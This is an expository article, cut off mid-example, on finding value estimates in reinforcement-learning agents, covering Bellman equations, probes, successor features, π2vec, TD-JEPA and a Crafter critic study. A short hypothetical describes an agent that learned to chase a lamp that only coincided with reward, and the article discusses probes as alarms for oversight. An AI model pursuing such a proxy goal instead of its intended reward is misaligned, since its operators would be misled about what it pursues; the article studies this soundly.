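# Predicting an agent's future reward from its internal representations

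## Returns, value estimates and three meanings of "reward-free"

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical score, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Many game-playing programs and robot controllers learn this way, and developers also use it to train large language models to solve problems and carry out long tasks. If an agent does well, the numbers its neural network computes while choosing an action may include an estimate of how much reward it will get from then on.

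Researchers look for such estimates for two main reasons. A readable estimate could warn an operator that an attempt is going wrong before it ends. It might also be evidence about what the agent is aiming at, since expecting reward means expecting things to turn out well by some standard. Both uses depend on exactly what is being estimated.

### States, rewards and values

A *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is something it can do there. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Every state s carries a reward r(s), which the agent receives while it is there. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

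return = r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81.

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy, and *policy evaluation* is the work of computing or estimating V for a fixed policy. The return from one state contains the return from the next, so values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

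V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s')]

Here s' is the next state and E[…] is an average over the states that might come next.

An example world has four states, A, B, Goal and Pit. The agent always moves from A to B, then from B to Goal with probability 0.8 or to Pit with probability 0.2. The episode ends at Goal or Pit. Goal gives a reward of 1, the other states give no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. We can calculate each state's value by working backwards from the end of the episode.

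| State | Reward | What follows | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | the end | 1 |
| Pit | 0 | the end | 0 |
| B | 0 | Goal (0.8) or Pit (0.2) | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| A | 0 | B | 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648 |

An attempt from A returns either 0.81 or 0, and the value of A, 0.648, is the average of the two weighted by their probabilities. No single attempt returns 0.648, so each outcome is a very noisy sample of the number that a predictor trained on outcomes should learn.

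Authors differ on where to attach the reward. This section attaches it to the current state, as does the neuroscience paper *Reward Bases*, which writes the values of all states at once as V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + …, where T holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Many textbooks attach the reward to the step into the next state, which gives V(B) = 0.8 and V(A) = 0.72 in the same world. The difference isn't substantive, but numbers from papers with different conventions can't be compared directly.

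Now suppose the agent can choose between two paths from B, a careful one that reaches Goal with probability 0.8 and a hasty one that reaches it with probability 0.5. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It is 0.72 for the careful path and 0.45 for the hasty one. The *advantage* of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), the difference between the action's expected return and the policy's expected return from that state. For an agent that always takes the careful path, the hasty one has an advantage of 0.45 − 0.72 = −0.27.

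### Surprise, actors and critics

The *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, is the change in expected return from one step to the next, including any reward received:

TD error = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

An agent that leaves B and reaches Goal has a TD error of 0.9 × 1 − 0.72 = +0.18. If it falls into Pit, the TD error is −0.72. The positive error is small because the estimate of 0.72 already includes an 80% chance of reaching Goal. Over many attempts the two errors cancel, since 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.2 × 0.72.

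When the estimates are wrong, the TD errors do not average to zero, and the sign of the average shows which way to correct the estimate. If the estimate for B were 0.5, the average TD error on leaving B would be +0.22. Temporal-difference learning moves V(s) by a fraction of each TD error as it occurs, so it can learn in the middle of an episode. The main alternative, Monte Carlo learning, moves V(s) toward the observed return after the episode ends.

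Even a perfect estimate leaves large individual errors at B, where the outcome depends on chance. Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Agents*, proposed that an agent should learn to predict its own squared TD errors so that it knows where to trust its predictions. In their example, a robot in a three-by-three grid predicts the colour of the walls around it. One wall's colour changes a lot, and the error there stays high however often the robot visits. In the four-state world, the squared error averages about 0.13 on leaving B and is zero on leaving A.

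Many training methods use an actor and a critic. The *actor* is the policy, which selects actions. The *critic* is a separate network, or an output head on the actor's network, trained to predict value. Training makes an action more probable if it leads to a better return than the critic predicted, and less probable if the return is worse. The actor can run without the critic once training ends, and some methods never train a critic. Finding a value estimate in a critic is trivial because the estimate is its output, but looking for one in an actor alone is harder.

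### Reading a network

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some quantity from another network's activations, without changing that network. Probes can read the activations at one token (a word or piece of a word) or pool them over a whole text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for pooling because, it claims, pooling recovers signal that no single token's activations retain.

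A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the target is success or failure, a final step turns the sum into a probability. A larger probe could compute the answer itself from other information in the activations, so its success would be weak evidence about what the network had already computed. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason. The experiment cuts off a language-model agent's run after its first, third, fifth or tenth turn, takes the 2,048 activations at the last token in one of four layers, and fits a probe to predict the run's eventual outcome. The probe is compared with a baseline that uses only how long the run has gone on.

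As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, researchers train a probe after the fact, and the agent behaves exactly the same without it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the network's later layers use it. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), which probes agents for signs that they are about to need something from memory, therefore makes claims only about prediction, not causes.

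Testing whether a network uses the information a probe decodes requires an intervention. *Steering* means adding a vector to the activations, often along the probe's direction, and observing how the behaviour changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes a similar test for a network that follows a board game. The test decodes the board from the activations, then edits them until the probe decodes a board with one square changed. If the network's predicted moves now fit the altered board, the decoded information contributed to its predictions. Steering needs controls because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the behaviour in some way.

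The usual measure of how well a probe predicts success or failure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen successful run a higher score than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counting half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ordering gets 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe whose outputs are all ten times too large does just as well.

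A perfect value estimate can have an AUROC of 0.5. Every attempt that reaches B has the same value, 0.72, whether it goes on to succeed or fail, because nothing at B indicates which will happen. If we add an equal number of runs from a second task, identical except that the chance of reaching Goal from B is 0.2, the correct values at B are 0.72 in the first task and 0.18 in the second, and the AUROC over all the runs rises to 0.80. This is a *pooled* AUROC, computed over runs of all tasks together. The *within-task* AUROC, which compares only successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model, is still 0.5 because the estimate at B is the same for every run of a given task.

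### What "reward-free" can mean

Reward enters this work at several points, and a method can do without it at one of them while relying on it at another.

In reinforcement learning theory, "reward-free" describes evaluating a policy so that anyone can supply the reward later. Russo and Pacchiano (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation*, study how to gather experience to evaluate a fixed policy under a set of reward functions. They call the case "reward-free" when the set contains every reward function with values between 0 and 1. Their algorithm explores until it can estimate the policy's value in every state for any reward in the set, within a chosen margin of error and at a chosen confidence level.

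The four-state world shows why this is possible. If later visits count for less, an agent that starts in A makes an expected 0.648 visits to Goal and 0.162 to Pit. The successor representation is a table of these discounted visits, with one row for each starting state. If the reward of 1 moves from Goal to Pit, V(A) becomes 0.162, and computing it requires no new experience. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) calls this ability zero-shot policy evaluation.

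The similar term "reward-free reinforcement *learning*" can cause confusion. It refers to a setting where the agent explores without a reward function and must then produce a near-optimal policy for any reward function it is given, whereas policy evaluation only estimates how well an existing policy would do. Exploring without the reward function can also require more data than exploring with it. When the agent has to learn about each state separately, the known increase is a factor equal to the number of states. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, proved that this increase disappears in linear Markov decision processes, where transitions and rewards are both linear in a fixed set of features.

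Work on probes is reward-free in a different sense, because a probe needs no reward when it runs but usually needs a great deal of it for training. A probe can predict an agent's return in the middle of a run from activations alone. This makes it attractive as an alarm, since a coding agent on a real task may not be graded until the end, if at all. But researchers usually train the probe on earlier runs that they have already marked as successes or failures, as in the experiment that cut runs at the first, third, fifth and tenth turn.

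The most demanding version is to find the value estimate with no reward labels at any stage. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried this on agents that play the video game Pong. One player's gain in Pong is the other's loss, so the correct values of any moment for the two players must be equal and opposite. They searched the activations for a direction with that property, without using scores. But other features of the game also flip between the players, such as which side the ball is on, and in the policy network the search found those instead. A commenter on their post said that bringing in the true reward would feel like "cheating". That seems right for some purposes, because someone who wants to learn what an unfamiliar agent is pursuing cannot assume in advance which reward to use for the labels.

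### What a value estimate is an estimate of

"The agent's expected reward" can mean the average return the agent obtains, the agent's own estimate of that return, or value under whatever goal the agent has learned.

The average return depends on both the agent and its environment, and measuring it does not require examining the network's internals. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) considers language models solving problems with checkable answers. It defines the value of a partial solution as the probability that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues from that point. Anyone who can rerun the model many times from the same point can estimate this probability.

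Many settings do not allow reruns. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, note that an agent's stream of experience never contains the true expected return, so researchers score predictions against observed returns, and the score covers only the situations that came up. They also show that a low error can be misleading. In their example, two estimators track the discounted future of a signal that switches on and off. One rises before the signal does, but the other has the lower error even though it only repeats the signal's value from a moment ago. An agent that forecast collisions this way would register each one just after it happened. The same problem occurred when an agent in the game Minecraft predicted whether it could touch a wall. A predictor whose only input was a constant had a lower error on a standard measure than one that used the pixels of the scene,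 although it could only report a touch that the agent had already felt.

The agent's own expectation is the network's estimate of the return, whether or not it is correct. It stops matching the return obtained when the environment changes. Suppose that the path to Goal decays after training until the chance of getting there from B is 0.3. The true value of B is now 0.27, but a network that has not been retrained may still estimate 0.72. A probe trained on fresh outcomes would learn to output 0.27, so it would be better at warning of low returns but would hide the agent's mistake. A probe trained to match the agent's critic would output 0.72, which is the agent's actual estimate but no longer the true value of B.

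Value under the learned goal raises a further problem, because the agent may have learned a goal that only coincided with the reward. Suppose a lamp hung over Goal throughout training and the network learned to head for the lamp. Nothing in the training data separates this aim from reaching Goal. If someone then moves the lamp to Pit, with only the original path open, the value of B is still 0.72 under the designers' reward but 0.18 under the goal of reaching the lamp. If a decoded estimate drops from 0.72 to 0.18 when the lamp moves, it was tracking the lamp.

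In practice, a low number is usually ambiguous. The agent may not care about the lamp, or it may care but misjudge its chances of reaching it. The commenter on the Pong project similarly suggested that modelling what a system wants may inevitably involve modelling what it believes.

### Why a policy might hold a value estimate, and why it need not

Dumas and colleagues think a policy network probably needs some internal representation of value to output an action. For example, it could choose between the careful and the hasty path by estimating where each leads, assigning each a value and taking the path with the higher one. A network that works this way holds action values, from which V is easy to compute. A representation of value could also arise less directly. If the actor and critic share their early layers, training the critic shapes activations that the actor uses. And in a long task,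 a running estimate of the chance of success would be useful for choosing actions, such as whether to continue or start over.

But choosing well does not strictly require any of this, and the reason is mathematical. Suppose that training adds a small bonus for randomness: at each step the agent earns, on top of the reward, τ times the *entropy* of its policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The number τ, the *temperature*, sets the size of the bonus. The best policy under this objective, the soft-optimal policy, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Define the soft value of a state as

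V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

with the sum running over the actions. Dividing by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one, and taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ

Both Q and V here include future entropy bonuses, so they differ slightly from the ordinary value functions. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that their equations reduce to the ordinary Bellman equations as the temperature goes to zero.

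At B the action values are 0.72 and 0.45. Dividing the gap of 0.27 by τ = 0.1 gives 2.7, so the careful path has probability 1/(1 + e^−2.7), or 0.937. The soft value is 0.7265, which is the 0.703 that this policy earns in plain reward plus the entropy bonus. Adding 10 to both action values raises the soft value by 10 but doesn't change the gap, so the careful path's probability stays the same.

So the probabilities determine how much better one action is than another, but not how good the situation is. In state A, for example, only one action is available, and it has probability 1 whether V(A) is 0.648 or 1,000.

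Language models face the same gap. They give each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by the exponential rule above. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts training action values from a model's logits, and warns that only the advantages need to be accurate at the start, while the state value "can be arbitrarily inaccurate". Comparing a model before and after training does not close the gap either. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) showed that the ratio of an action's probability under the soft-optimal policy to its probability under a reference policy is the exponential of the advantage divided by τ. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) applies this result to language models and concludes that the log-ratio gives differences between action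 values, while absolute values also require a baseline for each state that satisfies the Bellman equation.

*Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) goes further and treats a language model's logits as an implicit Q-function. This is fine as a working definition for an algorithm, but much too strong as a claim about the model's estimate of future reward, because it picks one baseline out of infinitely many that would produce exactly the same text.

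Knowing the reward does help. For worlds in which each action has a certain result, *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) derived a relation between the soft-optimal policy and the soft values, here with the reward in the state:

V(s) − γV(s') = r(s) − τ log π(a|s)

Rearranging the equation shows that τ times the log-probability of an action equals the TD error of taking it. Someone who has the policy and the rewards can therefore start from the end of an episode, where the value is known, and work back to the value of every earlier state. The policy alone does not determine V, because a different V would fit the same policy with a different reward.

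Xu and colleagues open their search for value signals in language models with the soft-optimal identity, which they explicitly offer as motivation, not proof. Their intuition is that a sufficiently capable policy may implicitly encode information about value. This is plausible, but it is a guess about what training tends to produce, since real networks are not exactly soft-optimal and could store much more than their choices require. They could also store less than the intuition suggests. At B, the gap of 0.27 between the two paths is enough to act on, so a network could represent that gap without representing 0.72.

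## Evaluating a policy before the reward is known

The successor representation, the table of discounted visits described above, separates which states a policy visits from how much reward those states give. Dayan (1993) introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, arguing that two states should count as similar if similar states tend to follow them.

### The successor representation

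Let P be the table of probabilities that a fixed policy moves from each state to each other state in one step. The table P² then holds the probabilities for two steps, P³ for three, and so on. Adding them up with the usual discount gives

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

The identity matrix I counts the visit that the agent is making now. The second form follows as it does for any geometric series: multiplying M by γP gives the same sum without its first term, so M − γPM = I. The entry M(s, j) is the expected discounted number of visits to state j starting from s. In the four-state world, where the agent reaches Goal from B with probability 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the table is:

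| Starting from | A | B | Goal | Pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.162 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To get a state's value, multiply each entry in its row by the reward in that column's state and add up the results. For all states at once, V = Mr. The row for A gives V(A) under any reward:

| Reward | Calculation | V(A) |
|---|---|---|
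| Goal pays 1 | 0.648 × 1 | 0.648 |
| Pit pays 1 instead | 0.162 × 1 | 0.162 |
| Goal pays 1 and B costs 0.1 | 0.648 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.558 |

An agent can learn M by temporal-difference learning, without any reward. The column of M for Goal is the value function for a reward of 1 in Goal and 0 elsewhere, so learning M means learning one value function per state.

The table describes one policy in one environment, so it stays accurate when only the reward changes, but not when the policy or environment does. If the agent starts taking the hasty path at B, which succeeds half the time, the row for A becomes 1, 0.9, 0.405, 0.405, and the agent can't compute this new row from the old table. If the careful path decays until only 30% of attempts reach Goal, the true entry for Goal falls to 0.243, but the stored entry stays at 0.648 until the agent gathers new experience.

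### Successor features

A table with a row for every state is useless to a robot with a camera, which may never see the same image twice. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with features, a list of numbers φ that describes what is happening. Their features describe steps between states, but the idea is the same if φ(s) describes a single state. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s)·w. Then

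V(s) = ψ(s)·w, where ψ(s) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …] and s₀ = s

The numbers in ψ(s) are the *successor features* of s. They satisfy a Bellman equation with φ in place of the reward, so temporal-difference learning can learn them too. If every state has its own feature, ψ is the successor representation again. When the reward changes, only the weights w need to change, and ordinary regression on a sample of rewards can find the new ones.

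Barreto and colleagues note that the linear form is not restrictive in principle, because the reward itself can be one of the features. But someone who has to choose the features before knowing the reward can't do this.

Suppose the four-state world has only two features, "in B" and "the episode is over", and the second is 1 in both Goal and Pit. The successor features of A are then 0.9 and 0.81. Because Goal and Pit have the same features, no choice of weights can give Goal a reward of 1 and Pit a reward of 0. A least-squares fit over the four states gives both a reward of 0.5, which makes V(A) 0.405 instead of 0.648. A fit over the states the agent reaches gives both 0.8, which makes V(A) correct, but only because 0.8 is this policy's success rate. The hasty policy has the same successor features, so these weights would also give it a value of 0.648, when its true value is 0.405.

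Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, use a general limit on this error. If the features can only express a reward r' in place of the true reward r, the value of any policy is wrong by at most

max |r − r'| / (1 − γ)

In the example, the least-squares fit misses by 0.5 in Goal and Pit, so the limit is 5. The actual error at A is 0.243. The limit is much larger because it allows for an agent that stays in the worst-fitting state forever.

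They call this difficulty "the curse of φ". The features have to be chosen using a separate objective, and nothing guarantees that they will suit later rewards. Their test used a grid of 104 cells divided into four rooms, with features that marked which block of cells the agent was in. Once the blocks were small enough, the error from misfitting the reward vanished, but other errors grew and the total error stayed about the same.

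An agent that uses successor features to choose its actions can earn much less reward when the reward is not linear in the features. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) compared successor features with a method that does not need a linear reward, on 300 tasks at each of several levels of non-linearity. The two methods did about equally well when the reward was nearly linear, but successor features earned less than half as much at the highest level of non-linearity.

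*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) proved that you can't choose good features by checking how badly the resulting values violate the Bellman equation. Averaged over either of two broad families of random rewards, the size of the violation depends only on the number of features, so it doesn't distinguish useful features from useless ones.

### From average visits to a distribution of returns

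The table M averages discounted visits over attempts. For an attempt starting from A, the discounted visits to the four states are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0 if it succeeds, and 1, 0.9, 0 and 0.81 if it fails. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* introduced the *distributional successor measure*, which keeps both lists and their probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2.

If we keep the lists of visits separate, we can compute the whole distribution of returns for any reward that is a fixed function of the state. If the reward is 1 at Goal and −0.1 at B, the return from A is 0.72 with probability 0.8 and −0.09 with probability 0.2. The average is 0.558, as before, but we can now see that one attempt in five has a negative return. If the reward at a state were random, the list of visits would not determine the return.

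Realistic environments have too many possible futures to list, so the method trains a set of generative models, each producing sample states from one kind of future. The experiments used a pendulum and a grid where wind pushes the agent into the corners. The method predicted returns much more accurately than a learned simulator of single steps, whose errors built up as it was run forward many times.

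In the windy grid, the method also compared two policies on rewards that were absent from its training. For one of these rewards, the first policy had the higher average return, but the second had the higher average over its worst 40% of returns. The method ranked the policies correctly on both measures. The ordinary successor representation could have ranked them only by average return, which may be the wrong measure for an operator who mainly wants to avoid disasters.

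### What the TD-JEPA bound guarantees

Another response to the curse of φ is to learn the features and their successor features together. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025), developed at Meta, does this from recorded steps without rewards. One encoder represents the agent's current state, and a second maps states to features that can be used to approximate a later reward. For each policy in a family, a predictor uses the first encoder's output to estimate the discounted sum of the second encoder's features over the future. To evaluate a policy on a new reward, one fits the reward to the second encoder's features by regression and takes the dot product of the resulting weights and the predictor's output.

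In a world with finitely many states, the encoders' outputs form two tables, F and B, with one row per state. If the predictor is also linear, it is a small matrix T for each policy, and the product F T Bᵀ is the method's approximation to the successor table M. Bagatella and colleagues count visits from the next state onward, which drops the current visit from M but doesn't affect the argument. They proved that for every reward r whose squared values sum to at most 1,

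average over policies of Σ (V(s) − V̂(s))² ≤ average over policies of ‖F T Bᵀ − M‖²

The sum on the left runs over all states, and V̂ is the estimated value. The right-hand side adds up the squared errors in every entry of the successor table.

The proof uses the theorem's assumption that the columns of B are orthogonal and have length 1. The regression weights are then Bᵀr, so the estimated values are F T Bᵀr. The true values are Mr, so the errors in value are the errors in the table multiplied by r. Multiplying a vector by a table multiplies its length by at most the square root of the sum of the table's squared entries. For example, if a table for one policy has a single wrong entry, off by 0.1, then no state's value is off by more than 0.1 for any reward vector of length at most 1.

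The theorem therefore turns a question about every possible reward into a question about one table. If the table is accurate, the values are accurate too, even for rewards that the features cannot express exactly. But it has limits:

- It covers only the policies in the trained family, and only on average.
- Nobody knows the true M in a large environment. The theorem adds that the table's error is at most some constant times a temporal-difference loss, which does not require knowing M.
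- The proof that TD-JEPA's training reduces this loss assumes that a step from one state to another is as likely as the step back. The four-state world breaks this assumption, since the agent never returns from B to A. Bagatella and colleagues suggest removing it as future work.

The experiments test the value estimates only indirectly, by measuring how well the agent performs on 65 tasks when it receives a reward after training. In simulated movement tasks with camera input, TD-JEPA averaged 629 points out of 1,000, compared with 582 for the next-best method. In a set of navigation and manipulation tasks where the agent read its state directly, an older method did slightly better, with a success rate of 39.0% compared with 38.0% for TD-JEPA. Good performance suggests that the estimates are good enough to choose between actions, but not necessarily that they are accurate.

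Di Ventura and colleagues classify TD-JEPA as "pseudo reward-free". Its training never uses the reward of a later task, but it generates reward weights and trains policies to do well on the resulting rewards.

### π2vec: predicting the return of an untried policy

Testing a policy on a real robot is slow, so a robotics team with many candidate policies would like to know which ones to try first. Scarpellini, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *π2vec*, used successor features to predict a policy's return without running it. The method works as follows:

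1. Take a vision model that someone has already trained on other data, and use it to turn each camera image into a list of features.
2. For each policy, train a network to predict the discounted sum of these features if that policy were in control. The training data are old recordings of other policies or of human demonstrations. At each recorded step, the policy supplies the action it would have taken next, and a temporal-difference update does the rest.
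3. Average the predictions over a fixed set of starting images, the same for every policy. Each policy is now a single list of numbers.
4. Fit a linear regression from these lists to the measured returns of policies that the team has already tested, and apply it to the new ones.

The fourth step avoids the assumption that reward is linear in the features, but it requires known returns.

An earlier method described each policy by the actions it would take in a fixed set of situations. Scarpellini and colleagues argue that this can be misleading, because two policies that both act at random choose different actions but have much the same effect. They scored each method by its regret, which is the difference in return between the best policy and the one the method picked, divided by the range of returns.

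On a gear-insertion task with a real robot, the regret was 0.27 for π2vec and 0.58 for the older, action-based method. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.62 for π2vec and −0.55 for the action-based method, which tended to put the policies in the wrong order. The evidence from a real block-stacking task is weaker. The regret was 0.036 for π2vec and 0.074 for the action-based method, but each figure had a margin of error of about 0.1, and the two methods' correlations were almost equal.

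The choice of vision model mattered a great deal. Across 12 settings in the simulated Metaworld environment, features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, gave a regret of 0.25, slightly worse than the action-based method's 0.23. Using the best vision model for each setting reduced regret to 0.15, but identifying that model requires policies with known returns.

Scarpellini and colleagues also tried π2vec without any known returns. They fitted the reward as a linear function of the image features and multiplied the weights by each policy's successor features, as in the original theory. The comparison method, fitted Q evaluation, learns each policy's value directly from recordings that include rewards. The task was a simulated assembly job seen from three camera positions, and the errors are fractions of the range of returns:

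| Camera | Error, π2vec | Error, fitted Q | Rank correlation, π2vec | Rank correlation, fitted Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Right | 2.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Top | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.56 | −0.25 |

The returns predicted from the left camera were off by eight times the range of actual returns, but they ranked the policies better than the more accurate method did. This can happen because an error shared by all the policies does not change their order. Such estimates can help a team decide which policies to test first, but they are almost no help in judging whether a given policy will work.

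*LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) uses π2vec as a component of a system that starts with a library of trained policies and a new task described in words. The system finds relevant policies, ranks them using π2vec's lists, and combines them by adding their action values. In simple grid worlds this sometimes matched or beat training a new policy from scratch, but it did worse when the task required planning several steps ahead. Each policy's action values estimate the reward if that same policy chooses all the later actions, so the sum of two policies' values is generally not the value of the combined agent's actions.

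π2vec treats the policy as a black box: it asks for actions and never looks at the network's activations. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) instead trains probes on the internal activations of robot policies, which is closer to asking what the policy itself represents.

### Reward-free exploration

These methods all evaluate existing policies. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced a setting where the goal is instead to find a good policy for any reward specified later, using only the recorded data.

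Collecting the data is difficult because it must cover states that matter under some rewards but not others. For each state and time step, the algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, then uses a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there. The agent then runs policies drawn at random from all those found and uses the data to estimate the probability of every transition. It can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because they hardly affect any policy's return.

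Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, with no discounting, and the final policy's expected return must be within ε of the best possible. When ε is small, the number of exploration episodes that suffices, with high probability, is of order

H⁵S²A/ε²

up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of episodes, and so does doubling the number of states. The same data then serve for any number of reward functions. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than order H²S²A/ε² in the worst case, so their method's dependence on the number of states is essentially optimal. With a reward known in advance, the requirement is of order H²SA/ε², hence the extra factor of S mentioned earlier.

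The dependence on S makes the method impractical for very large environments, and later work replaced the states with features. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) gives an algorithm for the linear setting that Wagenmaker and colleagues studied. The algorithm needs on the order of d²H⁵/ε² episodes, where d is the number of features, and changes its exploration policy only H times, which helps when deploying a new policy is expensive.

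### The reward still comes from outside

Even an exactly correct successor representation doesn't show what the agent is pursuing. The row for A doesn't identify any reward as the agent's own, and it is the same whether the agent heads for Goal because of the reward there or because of the lamp in the earlier example.

An accurate table also doesn't show what the agent expects, because it would hide the agent's mistakes, as a probe trained on fresh outcomes would. Finding the agent's estimate requires looking inside the network, and it is easiest to start with an agent that learned to predict value as part of its training.

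## Reading the critics and plans of game-playing agents

Researchers can read a critic's value estimate without a probe, but finding out what the estimate depends on takes more work. A high estimate might reflect a reward the agent is about to collect, or only some detail that often accompanied reward during training.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Counterfactual analysis* changes one element of an observation, keeps the rest fixed and records how the critic's output changes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) applied it to an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent sees only the area around it and has no memory of earlier steps. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe or mining a diamond. It also gains or loses 0.1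 when its health rises or falls.

The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation, a common actor-critic method. Naderi and colleagues froze it after 10 billion steps and recorded 10,000 new episodes. For each rule of the game, they specified how a critic that had learned the rule should rank several versions of the same scene, then counted how often the critic's outputs matched that ranking.

Mining a diamond, for example, requires an iron pickaxe. The team took 3,483 moments just before the agent mined a diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. A critic that merely associated diamonds with reward would give a higher value whenever a diamond was in view. In 96% of cases, the critic gave the highest value to the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe, compared with 25% expected from a random ranking.

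| Rule | Ranking that the critic should give | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds need an iron pickaxe | Diamond with pickaxe above the other three combinations | 96% |
| Iron needs a stone pickaxe | Iron with pickaxe above the other three combinations | 88% |
| Only ripe plants are edible | Ripe plant above unripe plant | 99% |
| Drinking protects health | Nearby water adds most value when health and water are both low | 82% |
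| Eating protects health | A nearby cow adds most value when health and food are both low | 83% |

The diamond, iron and plant scenes all come from moments just before a success, so they don't test whether the critic gives the right value to a diamond far away. All five tests also use a single trained agent.

The critic's output starts high in each episode and falls to near zero. This is roughly correct, because each achievement gives a reward only once, but the agent has no memory of what it has already achieved. Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic was using the agent's inventory as a measure of progress. They took one observation from a fifth of the way through each episode and another from four fifths, and swapped the inventories. In 89% of episodes, the critic gave both scenes a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one.

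In ordinary play, the inventory is a good guide to which rewards the agent has already earned, since the agent gets its tools by making them. But an agent given a stone pickaxe at the start has not yet earned the reward for making one, and it can mine iron sooner, so its expected return should be higher, if anything. The critic wrongly gives a lower estimate, an error that would never show up in ordinary episodes.

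The critic's reliance on inventory also limits the method. Mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, but the critic usually gives a scene with stone a lower value when the agent has the pickaxe, because a fuller inventory lowers the estimate. So the test can't show whether the critic has learned the rule. Naderi and colleagues warn that a similar shortcut in a more consequential agent could distort its estimates when other things matter more. They also consider the single output number a weakness, and suggest that a critic should output separate values for different parts of the situation.

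Sometimes the critic's output alone is enough to make sense of odd behaviour. The agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, which ends the episode without a penalty, while a starving agent loses 0.1 reward for each point of health it loses. Just before the agent entered the lava, its food, water or energy was nearly exhausted in 99% of cases, and the critic's output was negative in 72%. When the team trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped and the new agent collected more diamonds.

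This fits the idea that the agent had learned to avoid future losses, but it doesn't test that idea directly. The team altered only the critic's input, and the actor's choices could depend on something else.

### Recovering transition probabilities from Q-values

Counterfactual analysis tests one rule at a time, and someone has to think of the rule first. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover a whole model of the environment from an agent's Q-values, if the agent has learned Q-values for enough different rewards. Adamczyk had tried this earlier for a single reward in deterministic environments (*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, 2025).

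The agents in question are *goal-conditioned*, which means that they take a goal as an extra input and output Q-values for the reward that goes with it. For goal k, the Bellman equation is

Q_k(s, a) = r_k(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s, a) V_k(s')

where the sum runs over possible next states and P(s'|s, a) is the probability of reaching s' after taking action a in state s. Training normally uses experience of the environment to find Q. But someone who already has the agent's Q-values and policy can calculate V_k, and if they also know the rewards, the only unknowns left are the probabilities. Each goal supplies one linear equation. Letcher and colleagues attach the reward to the next state, which doesn't affect the argument.

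Suppose that the careful path from B can now end in a third state, Camp, as well as in Goal or Pit, and that the episode ends in all three. Call the three probabilities x for Goal, y for Camp and z for Pit. Under a reward of 1 in Goal and 0.5 in Camp, the agent's Q-value for the path is 0.72. Since B itself gives no reward,

0.9(x + 0.5y) = 0.72, so x + 0.5y = 0.8

The probabilities must also add up to 1, but many combinations still fit:

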